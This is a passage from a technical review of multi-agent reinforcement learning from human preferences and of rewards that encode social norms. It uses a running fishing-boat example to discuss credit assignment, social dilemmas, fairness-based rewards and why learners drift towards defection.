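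However, the proof only covers teams whose members choose independently. Suppose half the recorded clips show both boats keeping left in a narrow channel and half show both keeping right, with equally good results. Each boat learns to keep left half the time, and if they can't see each other's choice, they block each other in half of their meetings. The boats have not learned a convention, even though no other pair of independent policies imitates the data better.

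The idle boat can also benefit, because the weight is the same for every agent. When boat 1 does well, boat 2 learns to repeat whatever it was doing at the time, including drifting. This does no harm if the boats' recorded actions were independent and the linear mixing is accurate, because boat 1's successes then strengthen all of boat 2's actions equally. But if boat 1 worked harder whenever boat 2 drifted, boat 2 still learns to drift.

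Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which a team of units fights an enemy force. They wrote that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they made their own from 2,000 pairs of trajectories per task. In one version, a script marked the trajectory from the better-performing dataset as preferred. In the other, GPT-4o chose between the trajectories using a description of the battle. The table gives average win rates, in per cent, over the 19 battles.

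| Method | Labels from a script | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitating the preferred trajectories** | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| **Each agent learns separately from the comparisons** | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| **Reward model first, then reinforcement learning** | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| **Value learning with a plain sum (VDN)** | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| **O-MAPL** | 35.1 | 38.5 |

Agents that learnt separately, without credit assignment, did worst. Most of the improvement came from splitting a shared value. A plain sum already did much better than the other baselines, and O-MAPL's learned weights added only about three points. That three-point gain is uncertain because results for a single battle often varied by 20 points or more around the average. In tests on three simulated robots whose joints act as separate agents, O-MAPL clearly beat the baselines on one, with a return of 1,114 against 890 for the next best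 method. On the other two, its lead was smaller than the variation between results.

GPT-4o's labels produced better teams than the script's. The script ranked trajectories only by which dataset they came from, so it would rank a clumsy performance by an expert team above a good one by a mediocre team. GPT-4o's advantage over such a crude rule doesn't show how well either would match people's judgements.

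### Asking about one agent at a time

Judges can also provide some of the missing credit themselves. In the method DPM, short for dual preferences-based multi-agent reinforcement learning, they also compare agents within the same trajectory. If the model gives boat 1 and boat 2 scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$ for a clip, the chance that a judge names boat 1 as the bigger contributor could be

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

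A judge who has watched boat 2 drift will pick boat 1 as the bigger contributor, and the reward model learns to give drifting a lower score. This comparison doesn't show whether either boat did enough, so judges still need to compare whole trajectories. Mu and colleagues object that comparing agents makes little sense when their roles differ. For example, it is hard to say whether a lookout contributed more than the crew hauling in the net.

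They propose to give every agent its own judge, called a teacher, who compares two clips and decides in which one that agent did better. Their method, MAGPIE, fits a reward model $\hat r^i$ to each teacher's choices and adds the results together:

$$\hat r(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^n \hat r^i(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

QMIX then trains the whole team on this sum. Boat 2 still shares the reward for boat 1's work, but if boat 2 drifts, the sum now falls because boat 2's own teacher disapproves of drifting.

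Mu and colleagues prove that a team that maximises the sum reaches a Nash equilibrium, provided the reward models are perfect and several assumptions hold. They also show how errors in the reward models weaken this result. If each of $n$ models is wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$ at any step, no agent can gain more than

$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its policy alone. With three agents, an error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 6. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

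The proof assumes that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change is good for the team. It also assumes that when an agent improves by its teacher's standard, the others never lose as much as it gains. Both assumptions fail in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 if each teacher judges by its own player's payoff, because a player who switches to defecting against a cooperator gains 2 and costs the other player 3. The proof therefore doesn't cover the situations in which a cooperative norm is most needed.

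To make such conflicts less likely, MAGPIE adds a penalty when a teacher prefers the clip that the summed model scores lower. If boat 2's teacher prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$, but the summed model scores $A$ at 7 and $B$ at 9, the penalty is 2 times a small constant. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the sum for $A$, whether or not $A$ was better for the team.

Scripts acted as the teachers in all the experiments. On three small team tasks and a simulated mobile phone factory, MAGPIE came close to QMIX trained on the true reward, although it was slightly slower and ended slightly lower in Spread. In the factory, a separate agent controlled each of three stages, and the script for the first stage subtracted points if parts piled up at the second. The researchers had thus built concern for the team into the teachers, which they say is why removing the penalty for conflicts made little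 difference.

In Spread and the factory, MAGPIE also outperformed MAPT and an ordinary reward model for the whole team. The rival methods received a random label whenever the agents' teachers disagreed, to imitate an overloaded human judge. Some of MAGPIE's advantage therefore comes from an assumption about how badly people judge teams, which nobody tested on people. A real team of six agents would also need six sets of judgements.

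### Feedback in words

A person who sees boat 2 drifting might prefer just to say so. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, let people comment on recordings of the team up to five times during training. This is not learning from pairwise comparisons, but it deals with the same credit problem. GPT-4o reads each comment, decides which agents it concerns, and turns it into a reward by filling in a template. The comment that the red chef should be responsible for the onion becomes

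$$R = -\left\| \text{position of red chef} - \text{position of onion} \right\|.$$

The reward is highest when the chef is right next to the onion, so a chef who stands there and never chops it would also get the highest reward. The program combines all the rewards collected so far with the original task reward. It reduces the weight of older comments and raises or lowers the weight of the newest one depending on whether the team's performance on the original task has improved.

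In the hardest recipe in a divided Overcooked kitchen, three cooks had to chop and combine three vegetables. They earned 200 points for a correct salad and lost 50 for a wrong one. The full method reached an average return of 102.7, compared with 68.7 without weight adjustment and 43.1 with comments only at the start. In a separate comparison on the same recipe, the method with human comments scored 164.8 after 400 rounds of training. After 1,000 rounds, agents without feedback scored 27.4, and agents with a handwritten bonus for picking up or chopping ingredients scored 94.9. Because the method's own score differed so much between the two experiments, comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than comparisons between them.

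The timing of the comments helped because people could respond to mistakes they had seen, such as several cooks crowding around the same object. Comments that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, generated from the same recordings helped little because they were too vague, such as telling the cooks to improve coordination. With false comments claiming that all was well, the team performed only slightly worse than it did without feedback.

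That protection depends on having a task reward to check the comments against, and cooperative norms may not have one. If a person told the cooks to leave the last onion for another kitchen, the cooks' score would fall, and the program would reduce the weight of that comment as it does with a false one.

A person can also be a member of the team and answer questions while working. Suppose an agent shares a kitchen with someone who wants it either to chop or to serve, and it thinks chopping is 60% likely. Both receive a reward of 10 if the agent chooses correctly and 4 if it doesn't. If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to chop, which gives an average reward of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$. A question that always gets a correct answer raises this to 10, so the agent should ask if the interruption reduces the reward by less than 2.4. The person has no reason to mislead the agent,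 because both want the same result. Someone competing with the agent for the last onion would have a reason, so the agent could no longer assume the answer was honest.

### What the recorded behaviour must include

Most of these methods learn from recordings, so the contents of the recordings matter. Zhang and colleagues proved that recordings of equilibrium play are not enough to find an equilibrium. Their proof uses two small games in which the row player wants the number in the table to be high and the column player wants it to be low.

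| | Game 1, column A | Game 1, column B | Game 2, column A | Game 2, column B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Row B** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is for both players to choose A, and in game 2 it is for both to choose B. Suppose the recordings show only these two outcomes. Each outcome is worth 0.5 in both games, so judges are equally likely to prefer either. Even unlimited comparisons would look the same in either game, so a program can only guess which policy to choose. For any pair of policies, the total the two players could gain by deviating in game 1 and the total they could gain in game 2 sum to exactly 1, so at least one total is 0.5 or more.

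A single recording of one player choosing A while the other chooses B would show which game it is. Covering the equilibrium and every such deviation by one agent takes much less data than covering every joint action. If ten agents each choose once among five actions, there are 9,765,625 joint actions, but only 41 are the equilibrium or a deviation from it by one agent.

To prove that this is enough, Zhang and colleagues use a cautious algorithm. For each possible joint policy, it estimates what the agents would get by following it, using the lowest rewards consistent with the data, and what each could get by deviating, using the highest. It chooses the policy with the smallest difference between these estimates, summed over the agents. If nobody has ever recorded a boat raiding the bay, the highest reward for raiding that fits the data is large, so the algorithm can't establish that an agreement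 to stay out will last. The algorithm takes too long to run for practical use, and the proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features.

Their practical version replaces this with a simpler form of caution. It trains a model $\pi_b$ to imitate the recordings, and then trains the team to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h r_{\mathrm{std}}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) + \beta \log \pi_b(\mathbf{a}_h \mid s_h)\right],$$

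where $r_{\mathrm{std}}$ is the learned reward on a standard scale. With $\beta = 1$, an action that occurs half the time in similar recorded situations costs 0.7, and one that occurs once in a thousand times costs 6.9. This discourages the team from trying unusual actions that the reward model may have overrated. Without the term, the cooks in Overcooked scored 0. With $\beta = 10$, they scored 239. The same caution would discourage a form of cooperation that the recordings never showed.

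Zhang and colleagues then varied the recordings but kept their number the same. A program created the labels from the true rewards, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the average returns.

| Recorded teams | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts only** | −29.0 | 3 |
| **Three quarters experts, one quarter random** | −18.8 | 35 |
| **Half experts, one quarter experts with one weaker partner, one quarter random** | −18.8 | 222 |
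| **Equal parts experts, experts with one weaker partner, all weaker agents, random** | −18.9 | 239 |

Recordings of experts alone gave poor results in Overcooked and Reference. When both clips show excellent play, comparing them gives little information about what makes play good. In Overcooked, replacing some of the experts with teams that had one weaker member raised the score from 35 to 222, as the theory suggests, although scores before the change varied widely. In Reference, this change made no difference, and adding random behaviour was enough. In Spread, all four mixtures did equally well, and in Tag, the proportion of expert recordings mattered more than variety.

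These results give the theorem only limited support because all four tasks were team tasks, while the two games in the proof have players with opposite interests. When everyone shares a reward, a trainer can treat the team as a single agent choosing joint actions, so recordings of the team's best play are enough in principle, as they are for one agent. The weaker partners probably helped by giving the reward model informative contrasts, rather than by showing what a selfish agent could gain.

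The amount of data would also be a problem with human judges. Spread, Tag and Reference each used 384,000 comparisons, which would take one person more than 500 hours at five seconds per comparison. Larger teams were also harder to train. In Spread, a trained team of four did much better than agents acting at random, but a trained team of seven did worse than a random one, with a return per agent of −25.5 compared with −23.6.

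### What sharing a reward leaves untested

A boat sits idle in a team task because the training signal failed to show that helping increases its reward. It resembles a free rider, but once it learns this, it has every reason to help. In a social dilemma, by contrast, a boat may still gain from a raid after learning exactly how the raid affects the others.

Agents in Overcooked and StarCraft share a reward, so none can gain by reducing the others' rewards. High scores in these games therefore show that the agents can coordinate, which many norms require, but not that they would follow a norm that lowered their own reward.

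The benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a norm social. The agents generally play with the partners they trained with, so they don't have to work out what a stranger expects, and none of them can gain by letting a partner down. The researchers measured returns and win rates, so a team that wins by emptying the spawning bay scores as well as one that wins fairly.

A more demanding test would train a team on comparisons and then separate its members' interests. If the owner sold boat 2, the buyer would profit only from that boat's catch and might continue training it on that reward. The boat would still have the skills it learnt in the team. Its knowledge of where boat 1 is likely to be, for example, would be just as useful for raiding the bay unnoticed as for cooperating.

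## Which rewards have been used to stand for a norm when agents' interests conflict?

Once the two boats have separate owners, each boat can increase its own reward by raiding the spawning bay. A designer who wants them to cooperate can change each boat's reward, usually by adding a social preference, a term that depends on other agents' rewards. Most researchers write these terms by hand, but they can also learn them from demonstrations and comparisons.

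### How much concern for others is enough?

The simplest social preference puts a weight $w$ on the other player's payoff and $1-w$ on one's own:

$$r'_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,r_j.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator now scores 3 by cooperating and $5(1-w)$ by defecting. The two scores are equal at $w = 0.4$. Against a defector, the player scores $5w$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. These scores are equal at $w = 0.2$.

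| Weight on the other's payoff | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.2** | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| **Between 0.2 and 0.4** | Defect | Cooperate | One exploits the other |
| **Above 0.4** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

Once $w$ reaches 0.4, cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting, whichever move the other player makes. At $w = 0.5$ each player maximises half the total payoff, so the dilemma becomes a team task.

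A larger weight can do harm. In the gift game, a gift takes 3 points from the giver and brings the receiver only 1, so it changes the giver's weighted score by $-3(1-w) + w = 4w - 3$. An agent with a weight between 0.4 and 0.75 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and gives no gifts, but above 0.75 it makes the wasteful gifts too. Any agent with a weight above 0.4 also keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects, so the partner can exploit it.

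### Measuring the threshold in longer games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended this calculation to games with many steps. In their scheme, $n$ agents agree in advance to exchange rewards. Each keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R'_i = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

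The self-interest level is the largest share $s$ of their own reward that agents can keep and still prefer to cooperate whatever the others do. With two players, the weight $w$ equals $1-s$, so the self-interest level of the prisoner's dilemma above is 0.6.

Nobody can work out the level of a complicated game by hand, so Willis and colleagues measured it by training agents in two widely used games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never grow back once it is bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clean it earns nothing for doing so. The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four preserved the patches, but larger groups stripped them. They then lowered $s$ in steps to find the largest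 value at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best they had measured.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight on own reward, relative to each other agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| **Commons Harvest** | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | About 2.5 times |
| **Clean Up** | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | About 2 times |

In Commons Harvest, the average total rose abruptly from 295 apples at $s = 0.33$ to 540 at $s = 0.29$. Agents in the two larger games must give up more of their reward than players of the prisoner's dilemma, but they divide it among six others, so an agent can still value its own apple more than twice as much as anyone else's.

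A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that began training in a full group never learned this, so behaviour that looks selfish can come from a failure to learn. Exchanging rewards did not help in this game.

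### Fairness as part of the reward

A weight on the others' payoffs takes no account of how those payoffs are divided. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a preference that does, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning in 2018. An agent with inequity aversion loses reward when it is behind the others, and also when it is ahead:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

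Here $x_i$ measures how well agent $i$ is doing, $\alpha$ is the strength of its envy, and $\beta$ is the strength of its guilt.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined fairness with altruism in one formula:

$$u = \left(a\,R_{\mathrm{own}}^{\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\mathrm{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how selfish the agent is. If $\rho = 1$, the formula is the earlier weighted sum with $w = 1-a$. Lower values of $\rho$ penalise unequal outcomes more heavily.

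A third approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose maximin principle judges an outcome by how well the worst-off person does. The table applies all these rewards to the prisoner's dilemma, from one player's point of view.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Player exploits the other | Player is exploited | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights** ($w = 0.5$) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
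| **Inequity aversion** ($\alpha = \beta = 0.5$) | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| **Altruism and fairness** ($a = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.2$) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1 |
| **Lowest payoff** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With any of these rewards, the player does best to cooperate with a cooperator. Against a defector, only the player with equal weights cooperates. The other three rewards make mutual cooperation and mutual defection both stable, so they come closer to a norm that people follow if others do. These results depend on the parameter values as well as the formula. If $\rho$ is 0.6 instead of 0.2, being exploited scores 2.8, and the player in the third row cooperates with everyone.

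### Who does the cleaning

Wei and colleagues tested their formula on two agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. Both agents became cleaners in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for agents with inequity aversion. When the agents shared the average of their rewards, one cleaned and the other only ate in all ten runs. They also collected fewer apples, 0.18 per step compared with 0.31.

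Raising the altruism coefficient increased the amount of cleaning, while raising the fairness coefficient left the amount about the same but divided it more evenly. Nearly selfless agents, with $a$ at 0.1, divided the work and the apples very unevenly. Altruism alone does not determine who should do an unpleasant job, since two agents that care mainly about each other would accept either one doing it.

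*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found the same problem with five agents. Agents rewarded for the average success of the others produced 1,530 apples per episode, more than any other type. But the poorest agent ended with nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The best inequity-averse agents produced about 12% less, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. An observer who looked only at total reward would have preferred the first group.

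Fairness can also go wrong over time. A reward has to measure how well an agent is doing at each moment, and Hughes and colleagues used a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$x_j^t = \gamma\lambda\,x_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly they fade. By this measure, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with this running total and a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether. In Commons Harvest, where agents can fire a beam that costs the target 50 points, envy gave them a reason to shoot at whoever was ahead. The inequity-averse agents there finished with an average total of −1,935.

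Wei and colleagues avoid the first problem by applying their formula to future returns. Mohamed and colleagues add an estimate of what each agent will earn from its present position. Their best inequity-averse agents used this estimate, but the estimate failed when agents could see only part of the map, because the agents then reacted to gaps in success that did not exist.

### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

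All these formulas need to know how well the others are doing. A simulator can supply each agent's reward as a number, but a boat on a real lake sees only what the other boats do. Mohamed and colleagues therefore let each agent learn a model of its own reward, $f_i$, from its own experience, and apply it to what it sees another agent do:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j).$$

Here $o_j$ is what agent $j$ observed, $a_j$ is its action and $o'_j$ is what it observed next. The result is the reward that agent $i$ would have received in $j$'s place. A boat that has learnt what a full net is worth to it can use that to estimate what one is worth to its neighbour. But the agents need each other's observations and actions during training, which competing boat owners may not want to share.

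In Clean Up, agents using these estimates produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. The inequity-averse agents using estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member was more than twice as well off. However, they also had an estimate of future earnings, which the others lacked, so the result does not show that hiding rewards is an advantage. In Commons Harvest, agents using the estimates did better than selfish agents but produced less than agents that saw the true rewards.

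An agent that judges others by its own rewards will misjudge those with different preferences. In a test of this in Clean Up, an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Agents that estimated others' rewards this way still divided the return more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards. But whether or not agents saw the true rewards, they didn't give more or fewer apples to those that valued them more, so the test hardly depended on knowing what others value. That knowledge would matter more on the lake if one crew were fishing for profit and another for its only meal.

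### Helping whoever is worst off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, based a reward on maximin and recorded which norms emerged. Four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another, and died if their health ran out. An agent gained 0.4 when its action raised the well-being of the worst-off agent, and lost 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The researchers compare this self-imposed sanction to happiness at helping and guilt at failing to help.

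Each agent also kept a list of its habits as rules with a condition and an action. A rule counted as a norm once 90% of the agents had it, which in a group of four means all of them. One norm was to throw a berry when one's own health is high, one's supply is moderate and a neighbour is doing badly. Because the rules are explicit, people can read what the group has learnt. By Bicchieri's definition, though, these norms are closer to shared habits, since the agents need not expect anything of one another.

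In a version where each agent had its own allotment and some allotments grew more than others, the worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.8 among the Rawlsian agents, compared with 7.2 in a group without the sanction. The Rawlsian group was also more equal, with a Gini index of 0.10 instead of 0.20 (0 means perfect equality), and had higher total well-being, at 59.8 instead of 51.5.

It is less clear how much of this came from the maximin principle. Both groups also received 0.5 for every berry they threw to someone else, so throwing was less of a sacrifice than in a true dilemma. To offset the extra reward for helping, the researchers gave the Rawlsian agents 0.8 for finding or eating a berry and the others 1.0. This difference made throwing relatively more attractive to the Rawlsian agents even without the sanction. The sanction also doesn't depend on amounts, so an agent receives the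 same 0.4 for a tiny gain to the worst-off agent as for a large one.

### Selfish and moral language models

A utility function can determine a language model's training examples instead of serving as its reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. It builds on work by Tennant and colleagues, who explored fine-tuning language models towards cooperative moral behaviour.

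Lu and colleagues created a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o. The selfish version should maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version should also consider, in the spirit of Kant, what it would receive if the other player acted as it does:

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff}] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff if the other does the same}].$$

Here $\kappa$ is set to 0.5. This preference differs from altruism in the gift game. Each player loses 2 if both give, and a player who gives alone loses 3, so an agent with this utility does not give at any value of $\kappa$.

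The researchers wrote 400 examples for each version from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The payoffs varied, and the examples included the calculation as well as the best choice. For 80% of the examples, the researchers kept only payoffs for which the intended utility led to a different choice from alternatives such as altruism and inequity aversion. This separates the possible reasons for a choice, as a good set of comparisons would. The researchers trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without comparisons or reinforcement learning.

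The table shows the results as percentages, alongside those of 112 people in an earlier experiment. The last column is from a trust game that was not in the training examples. In this game, a player who has received an investment can return part of it or keep it all.

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Returns money in the trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 31 | 6 | 33 |
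| **Original GPT-4o** | 98 | 2 | 95 |
| **Selfish version** | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| **Moral version** | 89 | 6 | 88 |

The original model was already more cooperative than people, so the average rates don't show that moral training added anything. Comparing the models across six sets of payoffs is more informative. In five of them, two cooperators earned more than two players who took turns exploiting each other, and the moral version always answered cooperation with cooperation. In the sixth, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while taking turns gave 90 and 10, an average of 50. There the moral version cooperated only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. The moral version had learnt something about when universal cooperation is worthwhile, although in the sixth game it also cooperated after 38% of defections.

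The training carried over less consistently to other situations. The selfish version returned money in the trust game 55% of the time, although keeping it always paid more. Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices as one of two competing firms. When the instructions encouraged collusion, the original model charged nearly as much as a monopoly would, and the moral version charged the least of the three. When the instructions stressed competition, the moral version charged well below the competitive level. Low prices help customers, but the utility function counts only the firm's own profit, and both firms would earn more if they both charged high prices. A Kantian firm should therefore charge more than a selfish one. The model may have learned a general idea of moral behavior from its examples rather than the formula behind them.

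### Learning a norm from demonstrations and comparisons

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the norm and wrote it as a formula. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead learned several rewards from experts' behaviour and used comparisons to determine how to combine them.

The method first fits a separate reward to each expert's demonstrations. It trains a program to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an agent's, while the agent learns to behave in ways the program misclassifies as the expert's. The program's scores become that expert's reward. Suppose one skipper on the lake helps boats in trouble, another clears litter, and both stay out of the spawning bay. Their demonstrations give a vector of two rewards, $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, r_2)$. The researchers can add a handwritten reward for the main task, such as catching fish.

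The second stage learns a weight for each reward. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted sum:

$$P(A \succ B \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}(A) - \mathbf{r}(B))}}.$$

Suppose clip $A$ scores 4 for helping and 1 for clearing litter, while clip $B$ scores 2 for each. Two sets of weights on helping and clearing litter seem equally likely, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Under the first, $A$'s weighted score is 1.4 higher than $B$'s, and a judge prefers $A$ with probability 0.80. Under the second, it is 0.4 lower, and the probability is 0.40. If the judge picks $A$, the first set becomes twice as likely as the second, and the average weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). The agent trains on the new average for a while and produces new clips. The program then looks for another pair to show the judge, one where either answer would rule out many of the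 remaining weights.

A small number of comparisons is enough because they only have to set a few weights. In a simulated emergency, an agent could rescue six lost people or fight a fire. The handwritten main reward covered only the fire, and MORAL learned the value of rescue from 50 demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, the agent rescued 5.8 people on average and scored 40 for fighting the fire. An agent trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues, using 1,000 comparisons, rescued 5.6 people but scored only 12 for the fire. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward, so the difference reflects the extra information MORAL started with.

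Peschl and colleagues also tested the method on a norm that experts share. An agent in a larger grid could deliver packages, help people or clean tiles, and broke any vase it stepped on. One expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. The researchers varied the priorities behind the 25 comparisons, and the trained agents mostly matched those priorities. They then combined only the two experts' rewards and had the judge always prefer the clip with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both rewards discouraged breaking vases and their weights could not be negative, so no combination favoured it.

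On the lake, a judge who liked raids could not teach a boat to raid if all the boat's rewards came from skippers who spared the bay. The same restriction would prevent a well-meaning judge from correcting a fault that all the skippers shared. This protection also depends on leaving out rewards that are unaffected by whether an agent follows the norm. When the handwritten reward for deliveries was included, agents that gave it more weight broke more vases.

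The learned rewards may also work less well in new situations. Peschl and colleagues found that agents did worse when trained from scratch on these rewards, which suggests that the rewards were specific to the situations encountered while they were being learned.

MORAL had a single learning agent, so its experiments were not social dilemmas, and programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers. With random answers to one question in ten, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely. The second stage could still be useful in a dilemma. If the two rewards are a player's own payoff and the other player's, the comparisons estimate the weight $w$ from the start of this section. A judge who takes one player's side and compares mutual cooperation with exploiting a cooperator sees a difference in score of

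$$3 - 5(1-w) = 5w - 2,$$

so the judge prefers cooperation exactly when $w$ is above 0.4.

### A veto instead of a price

None of the experiments described here trained agents on real people's comparisons in a social dilemma. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) proposed the STAR framework, in which human teammates rate single actions instead of comparing clips. They give separate feedback on how effective an action is and whether it is socially acceptable, and the agent learns a model of each. The agent then considers its actions from most to least effective and takes the first one it predicts people will accept.

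One experiment uses a modified version of the video game Tetris. Agents take turns placing blocks and share the goal of clearing rows, but each likes or dislikes certain colours next to each other. The team can follow different norms. One forbids moves that make the team as a whole worse off, and another forbids moves that make any teammate worse off. A move that pleases one agent by 5 points and displeases another by 2 breaks only the second norm. The human teammates know which norm applies, and the agent has to learn it from their feedback.

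When acceptability is judged separately from payoff, no gain is large enough to make a forbidden action acceptable. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 5 to 10. A player that weights both players' payoffs equally now scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. If the two players had promised to cooperate, the larger payoff would not release them from the promise, and a STAR agent that had learnt this would still refuse to defect. But it would also refuse to break the promise when that was the only way to save a drowning sailor, unless its teammates had taught it that exception.

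## Why does reward training so often end in defection or exploitation?

An agent whose reward contains no social preference usually learns to defect in a social dilemma. Rewarding every agent for the group's total instead tends to produce agents that cooperate with everyone, including partners that exploit them.

### Two ways to fail

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 more if its partner defects. An algorithm that makes higher-reward actions more likely will therefore keep moving towards defection, whatever the partner does. If the partner learns in the same way, both end up defecting and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. This is the usual result of naive multi-agent RL, in which each agent maximises its own reward and ignores that the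 others are learning too.

If both agents are rewarded with the total payoff instead, cooperating earns each agent 1 more than defecting when its partner cooperates, and 3 more when its partner defects. An agent trained this way has no incentive to retaliate, because answering defection with defection would cut the total from 5 to 2. When it meets an agent trained on its own payoff, it keeps cooperating while the other defects, so it gets 0 every round and the other gets 5.

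### When a threat can sustain cooperation

An agent can avoid both failures by cooperating only with partners that cooperate. This requires repeated play, so that the agent can respond to a defection in later rounds. The simplest such strategy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever.

Suppose both players use grim trigger in an endless game with discount factor $\gamma$, which can also stand for the chance that another round follows. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 every round, worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player who defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

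$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma$, so cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At $\gamma = 0.3$, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting 5.4. The threat is also credible, because once both players have begun to defect, neither gains by stopping alone.

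Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, derived the general condition, $\gamma > (T-R)/(T-P)$. They checked which of the 16 fixed strategies that depend only on the last round are stable when two learners both use the same one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting is stable at every discount factor $\gamma$, grim trigger is stable when $\gamma$ is above 0.5, and no other strategy is stable over any range of $\gamma$.

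The better-known tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, fails their test. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round, so a patient player would do better to forgive the defection and return to mutual cooperation at 3 per round. Grim trigger has a worse flaw in practice, because one mistake ends cooperation for good. If two players each slip in 1% of rounds, the chance that neither slips in 100 rounds is only 13%.

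### Why learning rarely finds it

The calculation shows that two agents using grim trigger have no reason to change, but it doesn't explain how they would come to use it.

Suppose two boats start with random policies that cooperate half the time, whatever happened in the last round. Defecting raises boat 1's reward by an average of 1.5 now and doesn't reduce its later rewards, because boat 2's future choices don't depend on what boat 1 does. The same is true for boat 2, so the first training step makes both boats less likely to cooperate after every kind of round, even after mutual cooperation. Once each boat cooperates only 10% of the time, both cooperate in about 1% of rounds, so they get little experience of the situation in which conditional cooperation would increase their rewards. A small step towards grim trigger also lowers the reward of whichever boat takes it first.

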